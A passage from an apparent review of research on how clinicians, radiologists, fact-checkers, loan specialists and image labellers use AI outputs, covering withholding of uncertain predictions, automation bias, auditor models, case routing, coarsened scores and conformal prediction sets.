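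For the main model that combined records and X-rays, this figure fell from 0.739 to an average of 0.705 across different amounts of withholding, although withholding uncertain predictions should have raised it. The models were often uncertain when right and confident when wrong, especially about rarer conditions. A common method of rescaling the confidence scores did not help. Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised the average to 0.764, though Lechuga López and colleagues consider this only a modest fix.

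The clinicians' results allow a rough estimate of how good a filter needs to be. On predictions that were mostly wrong, treatment accuracy was 5 points higher when the system withheld them than when it showed them. On predictions that were mostly right, showing them gave clinicians 5 points more than they managed with no AI. Suppose that withholding a correct prediction simply returns clinicians to their no-AI accuracy. If a share p of the withheld predictions is correct, the change in accuracy from withholding, in percentage points, is

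5(1 − p) − 5p.

This is zero when p is 50%. If the deferral notice also causes the seven-point loss seen in the experiment, withholding a correct prediction loses 12 points instead of 5, and the break-even share falls to about 29%.

These numbers are too uncertain to set a threshold, but they show why the result does not apply to predictions that are only doubtful. If a yes-or-no model is well calibrated and always gives the likelier answer, even its least confident predictions are right at least half the time. An ordinary confidence threshold would therefore withhold predictions at or above the break-even point. The experiment better supports withholding predictions where a hospital has strong evidence that the model fails, such as for a type of patient on whom its past predictions were usually wrong.

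### Why a missed treatment may be the worse error

A missed treatment and a needless one lower accuracy equally, but in acute respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm. Ray and colleagues classed initial treatment as inappropriate when a patient did not receive a drug needed for one of their conditions, such as antibiotics for pneumonia or diuretics or nitrates for fluid on the lungs from heart failure. Of the 32% of patients whose treatment was inappropriate, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the others. The association remained after adjustment for several signs of severe illness. However, the study was observational and covered a single hospital, and patients whose illness is hard to recognise may be more likely to die for other reasons.

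*A systematic review of the effect of delayed appropriate antibiotic treatment* (Zasowski, Bassetti and colleagues, 2020) combined 19 studies of severe bacterial infections. The odds of death were 43% lower among patients who received appropriate antibiotics without delay. None of the studies could firmly establish that prompt treatment caused the difference, and the drug company Shionogi funded the review. Jabbour and colleagues cite the review, but it covers only antibiotic treatment and includes many infections besides pneumonia.

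Needless treatment can also do harm, because unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistance and extra drugs can have side effects. In *Acute Decompensated Heart Failure Is Routinely Treated as a Cardiopulmonary Syndrome*, Dharmarajan, Strait and colleagues (2013) examined 164,494 US hospital stays for heart failure. In 53% of them, doctors also gave drugs used for asthma, pneumonia or COPD during the first two days. Those patients had higher odds of death, intensive care admission and needing a breathing tube later. The drugs may not have caused these outcomes, since sicker patients or those with an unclear diagnosis may have received more of them. But the study does show that doctors often treat several possible causes at once. A deferral notice that made them less willing to do so would remove a common safeguard against a wrong diagnosis.

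How a hospital weighs missed treatments against needless ones doesn't affect the choice between showing and withholding the 28 mostly wrong predictions, because missed treatments were almost equally common either way and needless ones were 14 points rarer with withholding. The weighting matters more when a hospital is deciding whether to use the AI at all. Compared with no AI, missed treatments under selective prediction rose by 11 points on the mostly wrong predictions and fell by 4 points, not significantly, on the mostly correct ones. Overall, there would be slightly fewer missed treatments than with no AI if the patients who needed treatment were divided between the two sets in the same proportion as the predictions, but there could be more if those patients were concentrated in the mostly wrong set.

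### Wording and training that might help

The notice in the experiment described what the model was doing but didn't explain what that meant for the patient. A more direct version might read, "Pneumonia not assessed. This does not rule it out." The screen could also show the share of past patients with a withheld pneumonia score who turned out to have pneumonia. If that share were 40%, a clinician would find it hard to take the blank as reassurance. Neither change has been tested yet.

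The system could also withhold all three predictions whenever one is unreliable, which would remove the contrast between conditions with and without scores. In this experiment, that would have meant withholding 41 mostly correct predictions along with the 28 mostly wrong ones. Alternatively, the system could prompt clinicians to record their own view of each condition before it shows any scores. They would then have to change a recorded judgement, rather than merely overlook a possibility, to be misled by a blank score.

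Jabbour and colleagues recommend formal training that teaches clinicians to still consider a condition when the AI withholds its prediction about it. Since every participant had already passed a test on what a withheld prediction means, practice would probably help more than further explanation. Trainees could choose treatments for several practice cases with withheld predictions, then learn which patients had the condition in question. Missed treatments rose less among participants who had used decision-support tools before, which weakly suggests that such practice could work.

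Any new wording or training also needs testing for its effect on how people respond to the predictions they still see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and twice saw the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, when both groups received advice, people who rated their own financial skill highly accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73.4% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

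Part of the gap among the self-rated experts may come from the comparison group, where, instead of abstaining twice, the AI recommended an equally good alternative to people who had already chosen well. This may have made it seem less useful. The clinicians' accuracy on the mostly correct predictions was 83% with selective prediction and 81% with everything shown, so they showed no loss of trust in the remaining predictions. Before their experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues tested successive versions of their instructions on 360 people to check whether readers understood them. A hospital could test a deferral notice the same way, provided it also checked whether those readers still treated the patients who needed treatment.

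## Radiology: hiding, checking or rerouting doubtful readings

A radiologist who reads scans with an AI system must decide how far to trust its marks and scores on each image. Researchers have tried three ways to protect radiologists and other clinicians from doubtful outputs: withholding outputs at scores where they tend to mislead people, having a second model check the first, and using the score to decide who reads the case. How much these methods could help depends on how strongly wrong outputs influence clinicians.

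### The pull of a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion. The suggestions were right for all ten training images and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

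*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial product's real mistakes instead of planted ones. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. The researchers had picked ten of the scans because the software had marked something harmless on them, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

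| Readers' experience | Mammograms: accuracy with right suggestion | Mammograms: accuracy with wrong suggestion | Harmless vessels rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | The same vessels with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

The mammogram columns have no baseline without AI, so the 60-point gap for the least experienced readers combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The aneurysm columns measure the harm more directly because they compare the same vessels with and without a mark. Only the least experienced group's change was statistically significant, but each group had just three readers, so the 13-point fall in the middle group may also be real.

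Both experiments probably overstate how much people would trust the AI in practice, because they opened with examples on which the AI was always right. The camera-trap study also opened with examples, on which its AI was nearly always right. False marks may be even more common in practice than in the aneurysm experiment. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm, and the software has the typical accuracy that Kim and colleagues cite (91.2% of aneurysms found, 83.5% of healthy patients cleared), only about one in ten flagged patients has an aneurysm.

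Withholding such marks would still have a drawback. The least experienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. But they also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the falsely marked vessels, up from 9. Two radiologists added that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI mark even if they doubted it.

One proposed safeguard is to show the AI's confidence, as Dratsch suggests in the Radiological Society of North America press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). A study of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, gives some idea of how well this works. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues had eight pathologists diagnose 115 throat biopsies with and without AI. The AI's diagnosis appeared with a percentage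 score and a label of high or low confidence.

With AI help, the pathologists missed an invasive cancer 35 times in 312 readings. The AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35 misses, which involved just six slides, all carrying the low-confidence label. Two of the less experienced pathologists still followed predictions that the tissue was harmless or only mildly abnormal, while a specialist rejected one such prediction.

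Over the whole set, low-confidence predictions barely changed agreement with the expert diagnosis. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.52 without them and 0.53 with them, whereas high-confidence predictions raised it from 0.73 to 0.81. Withholding the low-confidence predictions would therefore have made little difference on average, but Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest making the warning harder to miss, for example with a pop-up.

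### Why an accurate AI did not help 227 radiologists

Wrong suggestions are only part of the problem, since an AI system that is right more often than its users should still help them overall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether AI helped 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each condition and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use, each with or without the other. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so they used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

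The AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the participants did. When participants could see its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. Seeing the AI's probability made radiologists more accurate when it was near zero, but made their estimates and follow-up decisions less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped them on cases where they would otherwise have been unsure and hurt them where they were already confident that nothing was wrong.

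An ideal reasoner could not lose by seeing the middle scores, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They fitted the radiologists' answers to an equation for how a person combines two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

Here "odds" means the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI's output adds to what they have already seen. The best fit had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much too little weight compared with their own. They also behaved as if that evidence were independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

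Underweighting cannot explain the harm, because someone who merely underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Treating overlapping evidence as independent, however, can move a person in the wrong direction.

For example, suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50% because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI's estimate is 40%. Taken as independent evidence, the AI's estimate seems to support the diagnosis because it is well above the 15% base rate. A radiologist who gave it full weight would go up to 79%, and one who gave it the estimated weight of 0.26 would go up to about 59%. But the AI's estimate is probably based on the same shadow, rated slightly less suspicious than the radiologist rated it, in which case the radiologist should go below 50%. In this example, underweighting the AI makes the error smaller,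 and training radiologists to trust it more without teaching them about the overlap in evidence would make their estimates worse.

The experiment's results fit this account. In 23% of the assessments, ignoring the overlap would push a radiologist the wrong way, and the AI's output increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25%, ignoring it should do no harm, and the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, a radiologist would move the right way but might go too far, and the error rose by 0.032. The three effects nearly cancel when weighted by their frequency.

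Amin and colleagues showed mathematically that counting shared evidence twice can make a doctor worse off. The chest X-ray study adds evidence that practising radiologists do count it twice. The study's estimates describe typical behaviour, though, and 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, but they tested some rival explanations. One was that radiologists revise their estimates only upwards, perhaps from fear of liability, but the radiologists correctly lowered their estimates when the AI gave a probability near zero.

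### Dividing the cases between AI and radiologist

If seeing the AI's output helps radiologists on some cases and hurts them on others, a hospital could use the AI's score to decide who handles each case. Agarwal and colleagues compare three options at every score: the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides without seeing the AI's output, or a radiologist decides with it. They value a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. They estimate from the participants' decisions that a false positive is typically half as bad as a false negative.

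When the AI's score was near zero, radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still. At middle scores, where the AI was least sure, radiologists did best without seeing its output. That leaves few cases where it makes sense for a radiologist to work with the AI, particularly since seeing its predictions slowed radiologists by about 4%.

The best way to divide cases between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists combined that output with their own evidence perfectly, they should instead see it in the cases they handle. The argument for withholding it here therefore depends on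 radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence, and would weaken if training could correct them.

The researchers calculated this division from readings that each radiologist made both with and without the AI's output, and no hospital used it in the experiment. Radiologists could not infer anything about the AI's score from a missing output, because the output was shown or hidden according to the experiment's design. Under the new system, a radiologist who receives a case could infer that the AI was unsure about it, and might read it differently. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such systems may change people's expectations about how difficult their cases are. Most of the evidence for withholding has the same limitation.

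### Withholding the scores that tend to mislead

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital based a rule for withholding AI outputs on how people behaved, not on the AI's error rate alone. Forty clinicians examined MRI scans of 200 knees for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI's diagnosis came with a confidence figure based on how often it had been right at similar scores.

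With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and among clinicians without training in sports medicine it rose from 79.0% to 95.5%. Out of 8,000 readings, the AI corrected a clinician's mistake in 833 and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 132. Those 132 made up nearly half of the 290 errors that remained. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the AI had misled them.

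As with the chest X-rays, AI made clinicians less accurate in the middle of the range, when the model's probability of a tear was between about 5% and 53%. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate, for each score, the chance that the output would correct a clinician and the chance that it would mislead one. Their rule withholds the output when it is more likely to mislead than to correct. This is similar to comparing the number of good and bad switches to determine whether showing an output helps.

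The researchers estimated that the rule would remove 41.7% of the misleading cases, or about 55 of the 132. Even if it removed no corrections, that would raise accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The estimate is probably optimistic, because they derived the rule and tested it on the same readings. They also only simulated a round with the rule in place. Wherever the rule would withhold the AI's diagnosis, they replaced each clinician's answer with the one that clinician had given without AI.

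### A second model that checks the first

A score can be high even when the model is wrong, so another approach is to train a separate model, called an auditor, to predict the first model's errors. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tests this on emergency-department records, rather than scans, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a hospital in Boston. The two tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and to predict at discharge which would return within 30 days.

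The researchers built three auditors, two to predict whether the main model was wrong and one to predict whether it was highly uncertain. The clinicians' judgements came from the records, but their reactions to the AI were simulated. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. When it did, they always changed the decision for patients who were elderly, had a severe complaint, took many medicines or had several chronic conditions, and changed it 20% of the time for everyone else.

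The table gives the AUROC for each arrangement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The last column shows results with the auditor that did best on each task.

| Task and hospital | Clinician alone | Model alone | Clinician sees every prediction | Auditor withholds some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
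| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At discharge, where clinicians were better than the model, withholding was far better than showing everything, but in Boston the clinicians would have done even better with no model. At triage, where the model was better, withholding did better than the clinician alone but worse than showing everything. An auditor removes some correct predictions along with the wrong ones, and losing the correct ones does more harm when the clinician who takes over is less accurate than the model.

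This loss was much larger with an artificial model that the researchers built to return the known correct answer 95% of the time. In Vanderbilt triage, the AUROC was 0.941 when the simulated clinician saw every prediction and 0.842 with the best auditor. The model's errors were random, so an auditor had no pattern to learn. Real models fail in patterns, which makes this a harsh test, but it suggests that auditing becomes harder to justify as a model improves.

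The researchers also compared error rates by race, age and sex, because withholding could treat groups of patients unequally. An auditor might learn that a model is poor for one group and withhold most of that group's predictions, leaving those patients without the benefit of AI. When the model was better than the clinicians, withholding was at least as fair as the clinicians alone. When the clinicians were better, they were either fairer than withholding or not significantly different in fairness. With the realistic model, withholding was often fairer than showing everything, and the fairest results came most often from the auditor that predicted uncertainty.

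The simulated clinician accepts every warning about an elderly patient but only 20% of warnings about younger patients with no other risk factor, so some of the difference between age groups in these fairness results comes from this assumption. Varying the 20% figure left the main results largely unchanged.

### What readers do when the AI marks nothing

A missing output may not be neutral, although both withholding studies treat it that way. The experiment on hospital treatment gave one reason to think so, and a mammography study gives another. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the UK's breast-screening programme examine 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion and silently withheld any that scored lower.

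The researchers included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) on these was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these images with AI. The drop in sensitivity suggests that a missing mark was not neutral to the readers.

False marks did less harm than missing ones. On 14 cancer-free mammograms with false marks, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, suggests why. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on one normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did when the software displayed marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, showing a doubtful output with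 its score was more useful than showing nothing.

A simpler explanation could account for both results. If readers recalled fewer women for further tests in the second round for any reason, they would miss more cancers and also clear more healthy women. The experiment cannot exclude this because every reader did the round without AI first. Having half the readers start with the AI round would have helped to test it.

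The researchers advise vendors to set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against adding marks, because these take time. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. With a given model, these goals conflict, because a lower threshold finds more cancers by marking more areas. To meet both, vendors need a model that better distinguishes cancers from harmless areas.

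### Letting the score decide how many people look

Rerouting uses the AI's score to decide who reads an image. CoDoC, a system that researchers at Google and partner institutions published in 2023, learns from past cases at which scores the AI was more reliable than the usual clinical process. It accepts the AI's reading at those scores and passes the other cases to clinicians. On past UK mammograms, where two people normally read each image, this would have cut false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers. Like the division of chest X-rays, this calculation reuses readings that clinicians made under other conditions.

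The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested rerouting on real patients. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score for every examination, but saw marks on suspicious areas only when the score was 8 or higher.

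Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the trial's results, which now cover 105,934 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings include those that the first reading missed. Their rate was no worse with AI, which makes it less likely that radiologists overlooked dangerous cancers while finding more of the others. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers found would never have caused harm.

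These results are compatible with the large drop in sensitivity on cancers that the software missed. The eye-tracking experiment included 14 such cancers out of 40 because the researchers selected them, but they should be rarer in ordinary screening. If software marked 90% of cancers and readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on the rest, a gain of about 3.6 points on the marked cancers would offset the loss.

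MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a system can vary what it shows by score and still improve care, but it tested several changes at once. The extra cancers detected could be due to the marks, the risk scores, or reserving double reading for the riskiest examinations. The score also measures the risk of cancer rather than the AI's uncertainty, and no woman's result depended on the AI alone. To isolate the effect of withholding the marks, a trial would have to keep the same routing and randomly vary whether radiologists see marks on the lower-scored examinations.

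## Fact-checking, lending and image labelling: full scores, coarser scores and sets of answers

The MASAI trial tested one combination of routing and display, and no screening programme could run a trial of every alternative. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to predict how well people will perform under many policies from a single experiment in which participants always see the AI's score. The researchers tested this method on fact-checking, which needs no specialists and has known right answers.

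Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could look things up. The AI, a 2024 language model called GPT-4o, had no web access. The researchers calibrated its scores using statements with known answers. About 65% of the statements were true, and the AI alone classified 73.3% correctly.

### Predicting a policy's accuracy from one curve

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's score every time. The researchers used their answers to draw a curve, V(x), which gives people's accuracy when the displayed score is x. For example, V(50%) is 62%. A score of 50% means the AI rates a statement as equally likely to be true or false, but people can do some research of their own.

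The next step is to work out which scores people would see under a new policy. If the policy merges several scores into one category, people see that category's average score. Predicted accuracy is the average of V over the displayed scores, weighted by how often each appears. Where the system decides alone, its own accuracy replaces V, which means using x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false".

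Suppose a policy merges the scores into three bands, with averages of 24%, 57% and 81%. V predicts that people will be right 73%, 64% and 79% of the time in these bands. The published averages imply that the bands hold roughly 13%, 34% and 53% of the statements, so predicted accuracy is

0.13 × 73% + 0.34 × 64% + 0.53 × 79% ≈ 73%.

If the system decides the low and high bands alone, its accuracy there is 76% and 81%, and the total rises to about 75%.

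The method doesn't require a theory of how people reason, because V already includes the effects of their biases and laziness. Economists call V a sufficient statistic, because a designer who knows it can choose a policy without knowing anything more about people's behaviour. The method does assume that people's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability. For example, people shown 70% must be equally accurate whether all the statements displayed that way scored 70%, or half scored 50% and half 90%.

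That assumption fails when people and the AI have the same evidence. A person with that evidence can only guess when the AI's actual confidence is 50%. But if the display shows 50% because the policy has merged claims that are certainly true with claims that are certainly false, the person gets every one right.

Whether merging scores lowers accuracy depends on the shape of V. For example, with equal numbers of statements scored 24% and 81%, people who see the separate scores are right 76% of the time on average. If both groups are instead shown with their average score of 52.5%, accuracy falls to about 63%. Merging 50% with 65% barely lowers accuracy, because V is almost a straight line over that range. The estimated curve bends upwards at both ends and doesn't clearly bend downwards anywhere, so the method's recommended policy is to show the exact score on every statement that goes to a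 person.

### Automating the confident cases

In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. When a policy withheld individual scores, people saw only the average for all the statements they might receive.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see scores on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
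| AI decides confident cases, people see no individual scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything, with full scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with three merged scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, with no individual scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions all came within 1.6 points. The largest miss was in the last row, probably because the statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people. A common alternative assumes that people answer as they would without the AI's score. It would have predicted 61% and 74% accuracy in the low and high bands of the three-score policy, where people reached 73% and 78%.

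The best policy let the AI decide when its score was below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise showed the score to a person, who decided. It beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and people with full scores by 2.6. It beat the same kind of policy with the scores withheld by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44), so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Assistance helped far more when people had to decide every statement, adding 3.5 points.

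People contribute even less when the model is better. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues combined the original V curve with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but it is predicted to raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Having people decide every statement with full scores would lower accuracy to 83.0%. No new participants took part, so these predictions assume that people would treat a score from the new model as they treated one from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of the model's apparent mistakes and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

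### Overconfidence cost more than reduced effort

When the AI was confident, people would have done better to copy it. They might have given its score too little weight, or their own evidence too much. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers compared the estimates people gave with and without individual scores, and worked out how they combined the AI's score with their own evidence.

The fact-checkers' main error was giving too much weight to their own evidence. Correcting this would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the weight they gave the AI. Perfect reasoning would raise it by 2.2. Participants were too sure of themselves, as 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. In the equation from the chest X-ray study, where an ideal reasoner gives both sources a weight of 1, the fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. The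 radiologists instead gave the AI far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement scored 100% than on one scored 50%. Overall, showing the scores cut their use of outside sources from about 69% of statements to 63%, but the estimated quality of their own evidence hardly changed. Judging by that evidence alone, they would have been right 0.1 percentage points less often overall, and 2.7 points less often on statements scored below 25%. These estimates assume that everyone combines evidence by the same rule, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis.

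### Calibrated coarsening in lending

Banks often keep a person in charge of loan decisions for legal reasons, so they cannot automate the cases in which the AI is confident. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose instead to merge the AI's scores into a few categories at carefully chosen cut-offs. They tested this with 149 US loan specialists who had 12 years' experience on average. The specialists decided on real past applications and earned a bonus whenever they approved a borrower who repaid on time or refused one who did not.

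Dreyfuss and Hoong set the cut-off they tested without measuring how specialists respond to the AI. It is the score at which someone who knew only that score would switch from refusing a loan to approving it. This was 50% in the experiment, where both kinds of error were penalised equally. It would be 80% if a bad loan cost four times what a good one earned. They prove that this cut-off is close to the best one if moving it slightly has little effect on when people follow the AI's advice, and if the cases in which they follow it are fairly typical.

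Showing people coarser scores can help because it changes their decisions in cases near the cut-off. Suppose the AI gives 100 applicants a 55% chance of repaying and another 100 a 95% chance, and its scores already reflect everything in the application. The right decision is to approve them all. A loan officer puts each applicant's chance at 40%, averages this with the AI's score, and approves if the result is at least 50%.

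| Display | Officer's averages | Decisions | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, 55% and 95% | 47.5% and 67.5% | Refuse the first group, approve the second | 45 + 95 = 140 |
| One category, averaging 75% | 57.5% | Approve both | 55 + 95 = 150 |

Merging the categories makes the marginal applicants look more credible because they are grouped with the strong ones. This can lead to worse decisions if the officer starts out more pessimistic. An officer who starts at 20% would still approve the 95% group if shown separate scores, but would refuse everyone in the merged category and be right only 50 times. Whether merging helps therefore depends on how many decisions are of each kind, which has to be measured in an experiment.

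In the experiment, each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays. The merged versions showed "yes" if the applicant's score was above the cut-off and "no" if it was not.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists were 4 points more accurate with the 50% cut-off than with the full score, and they decided about 7% faster. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused. With the other two cut-offs, specialists were about as accurate as with no AI, so merging scores is not useful in itself.

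All these figures are well below the 82% the AI would have achieved alone. The AI had all the information the specialists had, and their own impressions did not improve on its result. Coarsening the scores helped because the specialists then followed the AI more often. A loan officer who has interviewed the applicant may have information the AI lacks, in which case following the AI more often could do harm.

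Dreyfuss and Hoong also describe a version that does use people's responses. They estimated from each specialist's past decisions how that person weighs the AI's message, then picked the cut-off with the highest predicted accuracy. About 45% of specialists would move to the 30% or 70% cut-off, for a predicted average gain of another 2.5 points. They had not yet tested it on new decisions.

In fact-checking, merging the scores into three categories worked about as well as showing the full score. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the contrast with lending partly to overlap in the evidence, which is complete in their experiment and violates the assumption behind V. The displays also differed, as fact-checkers saw each category's average as a percentage, while loan specialists saw a "yes" or "no" that reads like a recommendation. That wording cannot explain the whole effect, because the cut-offs that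 didn't help used it too.

### Sets of possible answers

A photograph may have hundreds of possible labels, and then one score for the likeliest label leaves out what else it could be. Conformal prediction produces a list instead, with a *coverage guarantee*: the list will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. (This is not the "coverage" of selective classification.)

To build the lists, the engineer takes a sample of cases with known answers and looks at the score the model gave each right answer. Suppose that score was at least 4% in 95 cases out of 100. For every new case, the system then lists all the labels that score 4% or more. The mushroom with 60% for field mushroom and 35% for yellow stainer gets a list of two labels, while one with 98% for field mushroom gets a list of one.

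This works even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, provided the new cases resemble the sample. But the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. The lists could contain the answer 99% of the time for easy photographs and 80% of the time for hard ones and still reach 95% overall, so a user looking at a long list cannot assume a 95% chance that it contains the answer.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists on 450 people. The tasks were to recognise objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, to name the emotion in Reddit comments, and to classify names in Wikipedia sentences. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often.

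People did better with conformal sets than with fixed lists or no help on all three tasks. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. But the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it. The same was true of classifying names, but on the photographs people with help beat the model.

The advantage was largest when the set contained a single answer, meaning the model was sure. So much of the benefit came from removing needless alternatives on easy cases, rather than from conveying doubt on hard ones. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with slightly longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy dropped to 56.9%. The study had no group that saw only the top answer, so it cannot show that a set is better than a single label with a confidence score.

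Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal sets with scored labels in a study with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. Some participants saw the most likely label with its score, some saw the ten most likely with scores, some saw a conformal set, and some saw no prediction. On ordinary photographs, participants shown conformal sets did no better than those shown scores, and sometimes did worse. Conformal sets had some advantage on photographs that the researchers had distorted with blur, frost or snow, especially when the set was small.

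For one group of hard, distorted photographs, the ten most likely labels included the right one for only two in ten images. The conformal sets included it for nine in ten, but had 91 labels on average. The coverage guarantee doesn't strictly apply here, because distorted photographs don't resemble the sample used to build the sets. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage on such images was typically about 80%, instead of the intended 95%.

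The two experiments are easier to reconcile given what each compared the sets with. Cresswell and colleagues used fixed lists that gave no sign of doubt, so the length of a conformal set was new information. Zhang and colleagues used displays that already included scores, so a set without scores offered more alternatives but less detail. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is not well defined. The set "field mushroom or yellow stainer" could stand for probabilities of 60% and 35% or of 90% and 5%, and someone deciding how much more checking to do would want to know which.

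### Why showing the score did no harm in fact-checking

The best fact-checking policy showed people the AI's score on doubtful cases, but the score's contribution was too small to distinguish from zero. The camera-trap reviewers did worse when they saw the AI's prediction, which leaves unexplained why seeing the score didn't make the fact-checkers do worse too.

The AI's accuracy on doubtful cases is not the reason, because it was about the same in both studies. On statements scored 50%, the AI's best guess was right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. On the doubtful camera-trap images, the model was right 50% of the time and people about 60%. In both studies, people would have been less accurate on these cases if they had always followed the AI.

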